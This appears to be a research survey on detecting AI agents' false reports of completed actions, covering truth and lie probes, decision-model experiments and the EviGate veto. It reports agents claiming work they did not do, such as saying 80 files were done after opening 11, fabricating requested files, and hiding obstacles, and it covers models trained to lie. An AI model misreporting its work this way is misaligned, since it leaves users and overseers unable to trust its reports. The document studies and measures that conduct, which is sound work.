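| Before the first call | Open | False | False |
| After a failed call | Open | True | False |
| After a successful call | False, unless the agent updates it again | True | True |

The table could be used to test whether a probe detects truth. A probe for tense or aspect would give the same reading down each column, and a probe for error messages would give the same reading across each row. A truth probe would have to match every cell.

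The entries marked "open" are a problem for any probe that allows only "true" and "false". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third class for statements that are neither. However, its examples of that class imitate gaps in a model's knowledge, not events that have yet to happen, and it tests only single-turn inputs.

No published study appears to test truth probes on statements about completed actions. The closest work, *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), studies plausibility. It takes pairs of sentences about, for example, a probable and an impossible event, and averages the differences between their hidden states at the final full stop. The resulting vectors classify new sentences as probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. Updating a file is a probable event whether or not it happened, so these vectors would not identify a false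 claim that the file was updated.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of what the model believes. A probe that tracked likelihood would tend to score "I updated all twelve files" as true whether or not the model had updated them, because the sentence is a natural way to end a coding session.

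### Facts given in the prompt

Several studies do cover facts that come from the prompt. Schouten and colleagues gave models a description of an unseen picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and probed a conclusion that followed from it, "The children are wet". They varied whether the prompt called the description correct, called it incorrect or left it out. For Llama-2-7B, the average readings of the logistic probe at its most accurate layer were:

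| Probe's training examples | Description called correct | Description called incorrect | No description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without descriptions | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| With descriptions | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

The probes used the context, since a supporting description raised their readings well above 0.5. But calling the description incorrect hardly lowered the readings, even though the conclusion no longer had support. The second kind of probe did better on school science questions, where its reading fell from 0.92 to 0.60. A tool message such as "the update of settings.py failed" also mentions an event but reports that it did not succeed, so a probe with the same weakness could score "I updated settings.py" as true.

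For probes trained without context, an unrelated or scrambled sentence often changed the output about as much as a relevant one did. This could be a problem in long agent logs, where most of the text is irrelevant to any single claim.

Schouten and colleagues also intervened in Llama-2-13B by moving the hidden states of a supporting sentence towards "false". The reading for the conclusion fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the direction seems to play a modest part in how the model draws conclusions from its context.

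Bao and colleagues found that probes trained only on general facts also worked on questions about a supplied passage and on true and false summaries of articles. A probe may therefore not need retraining for facts in the prompt, at least for short texts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far context rotates the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The directions with and without context were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers, but they never matched. Context that contradicted the model's knowledge rotated the direction more than context that agreed with it. For each statement, Adarsh and colleagues compared a prompt with an instruction to support it and a prompt with an instruction to refute it, so their vectors may partly encode that instruction instead of truth.

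Another approach decodes specific facts from the context without using a general truth direction. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist) from "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, one probe identifies the names, another identifies a property such as a country, and a third step matches names to properties. Applied to an agent, this method might produce a list of updated files to compare with the agent's claim, but researchers would have to decide beforehand which kinds of fact to look for.

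### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe can also read facts from the prompt perfectly in training and then appear to fail, because its labels had two possible meanings. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be tracking either. With a rival they are always opposite, which means that for any such probe

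AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, a probe trained only on ally cases scored 0.006 for the truth on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the true value was still there, though perhaps only as a copy of the number in the prompt. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

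The same ambiguity would arise if every training transcript came from an honest agent. "The update happened" and "the agent should report the update" would always have the same label. The probe could then fail when the agent reports an update that did not happen, which is the case that matters. Training it on false reports as well would separate the two labels.

### False, believed false and deceptive

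A false report can be an honest mistake, so a truth probe and a lie detector have different targets. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false. Such a statement can be true if the model is wrong about the facts. A misleading statement that the model believes to be true doesn't count. The table applies these distinctions to the twelve files.

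| What happened | Is the claim false? | Does the model take it to be false? | Is the model being deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update failed silently, and the agent reports all twelve | Yes | No | No |
| The agent saw one update fail, but reports all twelve to please the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent wrongly thinks one update failed, but reports all twelve to please the user | No | Yes | Yes |
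| The user asks for an example of a false report, and the agent writes one | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent saw one update fail, and says only that it "ran the update on all twelve files" | No | No | Yes |

A probe that correctly tracks what the model takes to be true would still miss the silent failure in the first row, because the model has no evidence of it. Only checking the files would reveal that failure.

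It is hard to establish what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the context clearly states it, the model states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or the model must have learned it in training. The first is the most useful for agents, because a tool result that reports a failed update provides the label without requiring assumptions about the model's training. But using this label assumes that the model took in the tool result.

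The other kinds of evidence are harder to interpret. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to claim the sky is green may have changed its belief or merely learned a reflex, and that it is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They trained models to hide a behaviour and checked that the models' written reasoning acknowledged it. They tested detectors based on activations or answer probabilities, using balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The median was 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the underlying models to lie, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

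Hollinsworth and colleagues later did better on seven of those models and one of their own, with more training data and a more powerful probe. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. The same denial of a hidden goal can be honest for one model and a lie for another, so the probe was detecting more than the wording. But simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied worked about as well across the eight models, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

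The reason for a falsehood also affects whether a probe transfers. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts of definition, logic and fiction. The probes transferred well among these kinds in Llama-3.3-70B, but scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise, or when a prompt told it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the rules. A probe trained on all the data together worked in every setting, which suggests that a general direction exists but that probes trained on narrow data miss it. When an agent reports success because the user hopes for it, the falsehood may be more like agreeing with a claimed expert than like a plain factual error.

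No study has yet directly tested truth probes on a model's statements about its own completed actions. The closest data are in FIBS, Hollinsworth and colleagues' training set of 163,016 transcripts. Some of these show an assistant misrepresenting its earlier tool calls, but they belong to a mixed category that makes up 6% of the set, and the main results include no separate score for them. Other models or scripts produced nearly all the transcripts, so the model under study reads about tool calls it never made. Even a high score on those examples would therefore not show that a model can tell its own completed actions from the ones it only planned. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether probes detect falsification and other deceptive behaviour in agent runs, not whether they detect which actions the agent completed.

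## What happens when the action log and the environment disagree

After a refund call fails silently, an agent's input contains a log that lists the call and a database record that still shows the order as open. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built matched examples of this conflict to find out which source determines the agent's next step, and then searched the hidden states for evidence that the call had failed.

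### Models that choose without writing

They studied decision models, which choose an agent's next step without generating text. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines these as models that read a state, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for every option from a single forward pass (one run through the layers). The company TypeSafe AI announced the first, Jev, in September 2026, and several open versions exist. Decision models are fast and cheap. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Jev answered in a median of 0.2 seconds, versus 2.3 seconds for the reasoning model GPT-6.1, and cost about a seventieth as much.

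Mistakes in these quick choices can add up over a task. In *General Decision Models* (2026), Jev chose a customer service agent's actions while an ordinary language model filled in the details and wrote the replies. The typical run became faster, but fewer runs succeeded and the slowest took longer.

Decision models are convenient for studying completion because the model's commitment is a single number, such as the probability of the option "complete". They also produce no written reasoning that could contain the answer before the researcher reads the hidden state.

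### Five versions of one step

In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The log lists a tap on the Wi-Fi toggle, followed by a note that the agent has completed the goal, but the current screen shows the toggle off. The decision model gives "stop" a probability of 0.65 and so declares the task done.

To separate the influences on such decisions, the researchers wrote five variants of each step, with the same goal, question and unrelated context. For the Wi-Fi task, they would look like this:

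| Variant | Tap in the log? | Success claim? | Wi-Fi on the screen | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Yes | No | On | Stop |
| Done with claim | Yes | Yes | On | Stop |
| Not attempted | No | No | Off | Continue |
| Logged but failed | Yes | No | Off | Continue |
| Failed with claim | Yes | Yes | Off | Continue |

Let L be the logarithm of the probability that the model commits, meaning that it chooses the option that assumes the step worked. Three differences then measure the effect of each input:

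Δ_obs = L(done) − L(logged but failed)

Δ_log = L(logged but failed) − L(not attempted)

Δ_claim = L(failed with claim) − L(logged but failed)

The first changes only what the environment shows, the second adds the attempt to the log, and the third adds a false claim of success. An effect of 0.7 means the probability of committing roughly doubles, for example from 0.3 to 0.6.

The researchers applied this design to 1,235 steps in three domains:

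- **Phones.** The screens come from recorded tasks in 245 Android apps, which the model reads as text. In the failed variants, the screen is the one from before the final action. To commit is to declare the task complete.
- **ALFWorld.** In this text-based household simulator, a failed command returns "Nothing happens." To commit is to move on to the next sub-goal.
- **WebShop.** In this simulated online shop, the log lists clicks on product options such as size, but the failed page shows them unselected. To commit is to buy.

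### The record outweighs the observation

Four models were tested in all three domains. In the table, "wrong" is how often a model committed after a step that had failed but was reported as successful.

| Domain | Model | Wrong | Δ_obs | Δ_log | Δ_claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | decider-4b | 95% | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Phones | Kev-4B | 96% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Phones | decider-12b | 84% | 0.21 | 1.10 | 0.56 |
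| Phones | Jev | 88% | 0.61 | 2.31 | 0.95 |
| ALFWorld | decider-4b | 90% | 1.19 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| ALFWorld | Kev-4B | 80% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| ALFWorld | decider-12b | 97% | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| ALFWorld | Jev | 95% | 0.98 | 4.41 | 1.16 |
| WebShop | decider-4b | 100% | 0.02 | 3.71 | 0.07 |
| WebShop | Kev-4B | 53% | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| WebShop | decider-12b | 99% | −0.09 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
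| WebShop | Jev | 99% | 0.20 | 2.75 | 0.57 |

In every row, either the logged action or the claim has a larger average effect than the observation. For Jev on phones, logging a tap that did nothing made "complete" about ten times as likely, while a screen showing that the tap had worked made it almost twice as likely. A truthful log entry was therefore often enough to mislead the models, even without a false claim. On phones, the entry also gives the purpose of the step after the words "in order to", which may lead a model to read an attempt as a success.

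The comparison slightly favours the record, because the researchers measured the effect of the observation only after adding the log entry, never with an empty log. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a model that is already almost certain to buy can hardly respond to a better page. This probably explains part of decider-4b's result in WebShop, where even the claim added only 0.07. It does not explain the same model's result on phones, where adding a claim raised L by 0.80 on average. The observation therefore had at least that much room, but it added only 0.05.

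The preference is also not universal. Kev-9B, tested only on phones, weighted the screen slightly more (0.34) than the log (0.27) or the claim (0.24), although it still marked 65% of the claimed failures as complete. Training models to make decisions is not the only source of the preference, since Qwen3.5-4B-Base, the base model for the two 4B decision models, responded far more to the claim (0.51) than to the screen (0.02).

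### Where false records come from

The success claims in these tests were fixed sentences. To see whether a model would write such claims itself, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B the screens before and after each of 200 failed phone actions and asked it to summarise each step. The two screens in each pair were identical, and the prompt told the model to be critical. It still reported success in 78 summaries, or 39%. Qwen3.5-9B also judged which summaries claimed success, and nobody checked its judgements by hand.

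These summaries strongly affected the next decision. With a false summary, decider-4b, Kev-4B and Jev declared the task complete in 77%, 94% and 80% of cases, respectively. With an honest summary, they still made this error in 26%, 48% and 27% of cases.

Small details of a record can determine whether a model follows it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) gave Qwen3 models a current calendar entry with the correct meeting room and a stored note with an outdated one. The models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters practically never followed a plain outdated note. When the note appeared to be newer than the calendar entry, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases. A date only one day later was enough to raise the rate sharply. Models may similarly treat an agent's success claim as more current than the environment, since people normally write "done" after checking. Adding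 times to the log entries and screens would test this.

### Evidence that the output does not use

The models' decisions alone do not show whether the evidence of failure was lost or outweighed, so Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the step had taken effect. The probes used each open model's hidden state at the position where it reads out its answer. The researchers kept all variants of a step in the same data split and tested the probes on apps, household tasks or shopping goals that were not in the training data.

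The fairest test uses only the two variants with a success claim, which differ only in the observation. Across all five variants, a probe could gain accuracy by detecting that an action is missing from the log, because an unattempted action never took effect. The table gives AUROC ranges for the three open models tested in every domain.

| Domain | Model's own output, claimed steps | Probe, claimed steps | Text baseline |
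|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 0.51–0.61 | 0.74–0.79 | 0.59 |
| ALFWorld | 0.72–0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WebShop | 0.53–0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe's perfect scores are the least informative because the text baseline is also perfect in those cases. Every failure in ALFWorld comes with the phrase "Nothing happens.", and every failed WebShop page shows the options unselected, so the probe may be detecting only a leftover trace of the wording. The results still show that the evidence reached the position where the model makes its choice, which makes its poor decisions harder to attribute to missing evidence.

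On phones, no fixed phrase marks a failure, so the probe's lead over the text baseline is more interesting. But the baseline used only counts of words and word pairs on the screen and was not given the goal. A screen that shows Wi-Fi as off indicates success only if the user wanted it off. The model had both the screen and the goal, so the comparison does not show how much of the probe's advantage comes from inferring completion.

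A probe might also classify the phone examples correctly without relating the screen to the goal. Every successful example uses the screen after the final action and every failed one uses the screen before it, so the probe could learn only what screens usually look like before a last tap, for instance that they often contain a "Save" button. Testing on unseen apps reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because many apps share the same conventions. Pairing one screen with two opposite goals would be a stricter test.

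The phone signal appeared around layer 16 of 32 in the 4B models and was strongest at 55% to 75% of the depth. Probes trained on just ten labelled episodes beat the models' own outputs. In Kev-0.8B, however, the probe's advantage over the output was too small to be statistically clear. A probe trained on artificial template screens reached only 0.63 on real ones, so even within one domain it had partly learned the format of its training examples.

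### The same gap in other tasks

Similar gaps between probes and outputs appear in tasks that don't involve actions. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, gave models descriptions of fictional worlds, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about them. A probe trained only on questions that agreed with common sense recovered the answer supported by the description at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own answers were right in 35% to 53% of cases, and accuracy did not improve with model size between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

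Ding and Zhang also tested whether the models use the information. In Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how much the model's predictions differed between paired questions with cause and effect swapped. Erasing the readable directions removed 96% of that difference, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. However, pushing the hidden state along the same directions did not reliably change the answer. Replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this was at a late layer, where the copied state may already have contained a prepared "yes" or "no". The model seems to use the information, but the information does not seem to determine the answer.

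Whether a model uses information that a probe can read depends on the task and the training. In a task about the last letter of a word in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the largest models answered as accurately as the probes, which were at least 99% accurate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with versions that had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Probes could read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models still answered badly until post-training corrected their answers. On judging whether a human or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average.

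### Following the conflict through the layers

To see how the record comes to dominate, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used activation patching between paired variants of a step, one layer at a time and only at the answer position. The share of an input's effect present at that layer is

share = [L(patched) − L(original)] / [L(paired) − L(original)]

Suppose L is −0.2 with a false claim and −1.0 without it. If copying in the state from the version without the claim lowers L to −0.4, the share is −0.2/−0.8, or 25%. The other 75% of the claim's effect reaches the answer position in later layers, through the other tokens.

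In decider-4b, which has 32 layers, the process went as follows:

1. Before layer 16, patching had no effect.
2. By layer 24, the observation's share was 60% on phones and 72% in ALFWorld. The claim's share was only 25% and 21%, and that of a logged click in WebShop was 12%.
3. By layer 30, the last three shares had risen to 62%, 46% and 61%.

In the larger decider-12b, which has 48 layers, the inputs arrive in the same order, though closer together on phones. The table gives each input's share at four layers.

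| Domain | Input | Layer 28 | Layer 32 | Layer 36 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | Observation | 23% | 66% | 82% | 95% |
| Phones | Logged action | 6% | 42% | 68% | 85% |
| Phones | Claim | 5% | 38% | 67% | 85% |
| ALFWorld | Observation | 7% | 50% | 70% | 87% |
| ALFWorld | Logged action | 4% | 31% | 50% | 74% |
| ALFWorld | Claim | 2% | 22% | 40% | 67% |
| WebShop | Observation | 5% | 46% | 69% | 88% |
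| WebShop | Logged action | 1% | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| WebShop | Claim | 3% | 22% | 44% | 73% |

For decider-4b on phones, the claim may already outweigh the screen at layer 24. Each share is a fraction of that input's own effect, and the effects differ greatly in size. 60% of the observation's average effect is about 0.03, while 25% of the claim's is 0.20. This calculation is rough because the patching used only pairs whose L differed by more than 0.2. In ALFWorld, the same calculation gives 0.86 for the observation and 0.27 for the claim, which fits much better with the model first settling on the truth and the record overriding it later.

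Further experiments show that the model takes information from the record's tokens before the last layers. When the researchers deleted those tokens from layer 12 onwards, decider-4b wrongly moved on after 26% of failed ALFWorld steps instead of 59%. Deleting them from layer 20 onwards changed nothing, probably because the information had already spread to later tokens, such as those of the question and the options. Laubrock found something similar for judgements about a text, where the states after the text carried the effect of post-training from the middle layers onwards.

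Without any action log in its input, decider-4b marked only 2% of failed steps on phones as complete, but it also marked 93% of successful steps as incomplete. The model needs the log to track its progress because a single screen often doesn't show how far it has got.

None of these experiments isolates a representation of which account the model is following. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, found one for a related conflict, in which two documents gave different answers to a question. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, one direction predicted which document the answer would come from with an AUROC of 0.99. Steering along it raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, and steering the other way lowered it to 32.2%. Random directions had almost no effect. Researchers could measure the conflict in an agent by combining a direction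 like this one, which shows which account the model follows, with a probe for "this step worked", which detects which account is right.

### A veto from the middle layers

Even if the output ignores the evidence of failure, software outside the model can use it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues built EviGate, which works as follows:

1. The decision model processes the state and proposes an option.
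2. If the option would commit the agent, EviGate applies a linear probe to the hidden state at a middle layer. The result, s, estimates the probability that the last step worked.
3. If s is below a threshold, EviGate vetoes the option and the agent takes the best one that does not commit it.

In the Wi-Fi example, s was 0.00, so the veto stops the agent from declaring the task done. The forward pass already computes the hidden state, and the check added at most 2% to the time per decision. On recorded phone steps, the check was useful but far from reliable. With decider-4b, it let through 25% of failed steps and blocked 27% of successful ones.

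The researchers then ran full agents in which decider-4b chose the actions. They made actions fail silently 30% of the time in ALFWorld and WebShop. For phone tasks, they used a text simulator in which the decisive tap failed 40% of the time on the first attempt, and 70% of failures produced a false record. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents completed.

| Condition | Phone simulator | ALFWorld | WebShop |
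|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 77.2 | 42.5 | 8.5 |
| Ask the model whether the last step worked | 83.2 | 61.2 | 7.0 |
| EviGate fitted on the offline variants | Not run | 58.2 | 2.5 |
| EviGate fitted on states from the target setting | 82.4 | 61.2 | 13.5 |
| Random vetoes at about the same rate | 77.6 | 58.2 | 4.5 |

When fitted on suitable states, EviGate improved success by 5.1 points on phones, 18.7 in ALFWorld and 5.0 in WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is the largest but provides the weakest evidence for the probe, because random vetoes achieved 15.7 of the 18.7 points and the remaining difference could be chance. About 80% of the steps that EviGate checked in ALFWorld had failed, so trying again was usually sensible. Random vetoes did not help on phones or in WebShop, so the benefit there came from blocking the right decisions.

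After a veto, the WebShop agent often kept browsing until it ran out of steps instead of selecting the missing option. With EviGate it made 46 purchases instead of 78, but the success rates imply that about 59% were correct, up from 22%.

EviGate did not work in live agents when fitted on the five variants described above. In WebShop it vetoed 95% of purchases, and in ALFWorld it did no better than random vetoes. Unlike the variants, live logs have a written thought before every action and different sequences of pages. Fitting the probe with a few hundred labelled states from the agent itself fixed the problem. The probe therefore depended on the format of its examples, which the perfect offline scores had not shown.

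A text classifier was also perfect on the offline ALFWorld and WebShop examples, so a simple rule might match EviGate there, such as searching for "Nothing happens." or checking whether the options are selected. The live comparison did not include such a rule.

EviGate's probe could also choose among 16 attempts at the same purchase. It picked a successful attempt for 40% of goals, compared with 28% for the model's own judgement and a maximum possible 44%. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that could detect reasoning errors did no better than chance at selecting among solutions. The WebShop task is easier because the page shows whether the options are selected.

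### Asking the model instead

Asking the decision model whether its last step had succeeded worked as well as EviGate on phones and in ALFWorld, but it nearly doubled the computing time per decision and failed in WebShop. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* helps explain why a separate question can work. It compared how 17 fast systems (the open ones had up to 31 billion parameters) answered factual questions about a situation and questions about the next action. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where they answered every factual question correctly.

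Those factual questions often did not cover everything the decision required, so the study also included situations in which four facts and a list of rules fully determined the action. Jev chose correctly every time when it received only the facts, but 79% of the time when it had to extract them from the log. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the input raised this to 97%. GPT-6.1, which reasons before answering, scored 93% from the log, and most of its errors involved a misread fact. On ordinary situations from the benchmark, most systems gained only two to five points when given their own answers.

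These results suggest that the gap between reading a fact and acting on it also occurs in models with more than 12 billion parameters. They don't show that large models resist false logs, because the logs tested were correct but hard to combine.

### Training the output to use the evidence

The main alternative to a veto is to train the model itself. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned decider-4b with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, here about 0.8% of the total. The training combined two terms:

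−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), and KL(q_base ‖ q)

Here p is the probability of committing, and y is 1 if the step worked and 0 otherwise. The first term pushes p towards the correct value. The second discourages unnecessary changes by measuring how far the model's preferences among the other options, q, have moved from the original ones, q_base. The table shows how often the model still committed after a step failed but was falsely reported as successful.

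| Test domain | Before training | Trained on 2,755 phone states | Trained on 1,000 states per domain | Trained on 2,755 phone states and 1,000 from each other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 91% | 47% | 89% | 47% |
| ALFWorld | 90% | 91% | 0% | 0.3% |
| WebShop | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

On unseen apps, the model trained on phones responded much more to the screen than to the claim, reversing the original pattern. But its behaviour in ALFWorld and WebShop did not improve. It had learned to recognise failure on phone screens without learning a general rule to trust the environment over the log. Laubrock reports a worse case of narrow learning, in which training on 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved a model's judgements of authorship for newspapers and textbooks but reversed them for chat messages.

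The trained model's output reached an AUROC of 0.84 on claimed phone steps, compared with 0.74 for the probe on the original model. Fine-tuning may therefore have done more than connect the output to an existing signal. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) makes this point about models that judge geometric relations, since LoRA can change both what a model represents and how it turns that into an answer.

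Fine-tuning and EviGate both need labelled examples from the setting where the agent will work. Fine-tuning needed thousands, compared with a few hundred for EviGate, and unlike EviGate it changes the model, which may also serve other purposes. The researchers tested fine-tuning only on recorded states, so we don't know which method would help a live agent more.

### Whose log the models read

All the silent failures in the live experiments were introduced on purpose, and how often they occur in ordinary use is unknown. The live phone agent ran in a simulator with simple screens. The internal evidence comes from open models with at most 12 billion parameters. Jev makes similar errors, but its hidden states are not available.

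In the probing and patching experiments, the models read records of actions they had not taken, which came from phone task demonstrations, a scripted household expert and prepared shopping clicks. In the live ALFWorld and WebShop tests, decider-4b chose the actions, but another model wrote the thoughts in the record. An agent that made the refund call itself might still have hidden states from that decision to draw on. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents that did act, but examined only their behaviour. It found that they responded more to a false claim by the requester than to missing evidence.

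The probes also did not separate every status an action can have. The "not attempted" and "logged but failed" variants had the same label because neither step took effect. A probe can score both low by detecting a missing result, without distinguishing a refund the agent never attempted from one that failed. Training a second probe on these two variants would not be enough, because it could tell them apart by whether the log contains an entry for the refund. The log would have to mention the refund call in both cases, once as a call the agent is about to send and once as a call that failed after the agent sent it.

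## How often agents report work they did not do

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote most of the false success claims in their tests themselves, but agents also make such claims in ordinary use. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a user asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to go through 80 files and fix what it could. The agent said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

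To measure how often this happens, researchers need something to check the claim against. Three measures use different evidence.

| Measure | What researchers check the claim against | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The final state of the environment | The agent says a refund has gone through, but the database shows none |
| Overclaiming | The agent's own tool calls | The agent says it reviewed every file, but it never opened some of them |
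| Upward deception | A task that researchers have made impossible | The agent answers a question about a file that it could not open |

False success includes honest mistakes, because a refund call can fail silently. When an agent overclaims, its transcript contains the evidence against the claim, and in most upward deception tasks a tool has returned an error. The rates also have different denominators, so they can't be ranked.

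### Claims checked against the environment

Advani analysed 9,876 published runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The benchmark's grader had marked 1,730 of these runs as failures. Advani sorted the failed runs by their closing messages, using search patterns for claims such as "all set" and for admissions such as "unable". The last column below is calculated from Advani's figures.

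| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failed runs | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | About 10% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | About 10% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | About 0.4% |

Human labels agreed with the search patterns on 91.5% of 200 failed runs. Some of the agents' claims in failed runs may be true, because the grader scores the task as a whole. For example, an agent that cancels a booking but refunds the wrong card fails the task, even though its statement "your booking has been successfully cancelled" is true.

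In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change the system. Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims, but warns that the evidence comes from one domain with 15 cases. False success also varied widely by model, making up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. That model tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

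The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents use simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. When they finish, they write "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. This figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status, and two types of agent that always wrote "success" on finishing. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old. False claims were more common on easy tasks (88.2% of explicit claims in failed runs) than on the hardest (70.1%). On easy tasks, they typically came after fewer actions than admissions of failure.

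### Claims checked against the agent's own actions

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents did the work they described, which a failed run alone does not show. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents review collections of files. The five scenarios include planning a software team's work, checking mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context, and nothing is broken.

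The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool showed the agent at least one line found in no other file, which is a generous standard. They ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three scenarios. They then gave a judge model a list of the untouched files, and it sorted the incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or claimed a complete review. The table shows eight of the models and the total.

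| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted | Not mentioned | Claimed complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
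| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Agents left 67.9% of reviews incomplete, and Smyth and colleagues call 80.4% of those misleading. They count both explicit false claims and failures to mention what was skipped. Strictly, only the explicit claims are false completion claims, and they appeared in 53% of incomplete reviews, or 36% of all reviews. The distinction matters most for Grok-4.6, which usually did not mention the files it had skipped. That omission is still a fault, because the prompt asked agents to report how they had scoped the review.

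The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, so the false claim doesn't cause the misses. They mostly come from not reading the relevant lines. But the false claim gives the user no reason to look for the missed defects.

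Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday tasks, but they show that the behaviour persists in recent models and that reading more of the files does not eliminate it. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to other agents, called subagents, more reviews covered every file. Of the incomplete reviews, 83% to 100% were still misleading, depending on the model.

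### Tasks that agents cannot complete

The files in OverclaimBench were there to be read. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, instead gave agents 200 tasks with some obstacle, such as a broken tool. They define upward deception by comparing two judgements of the same run:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is the full record of what it did. Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the condition holds when the report looks like a success but the run was a failure. The name comes from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The table shows averages over 11 models.

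| Obstacle | Obstacle not reported | Fabricated file |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% | – |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% | – |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% (and used the similar file) | – |
| There is no tool for downloading the file | 72.1% | 22.3% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 45.0% |

In the most serious cases, the agent wrote a medical record or policy report itself, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were a downloaded file. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

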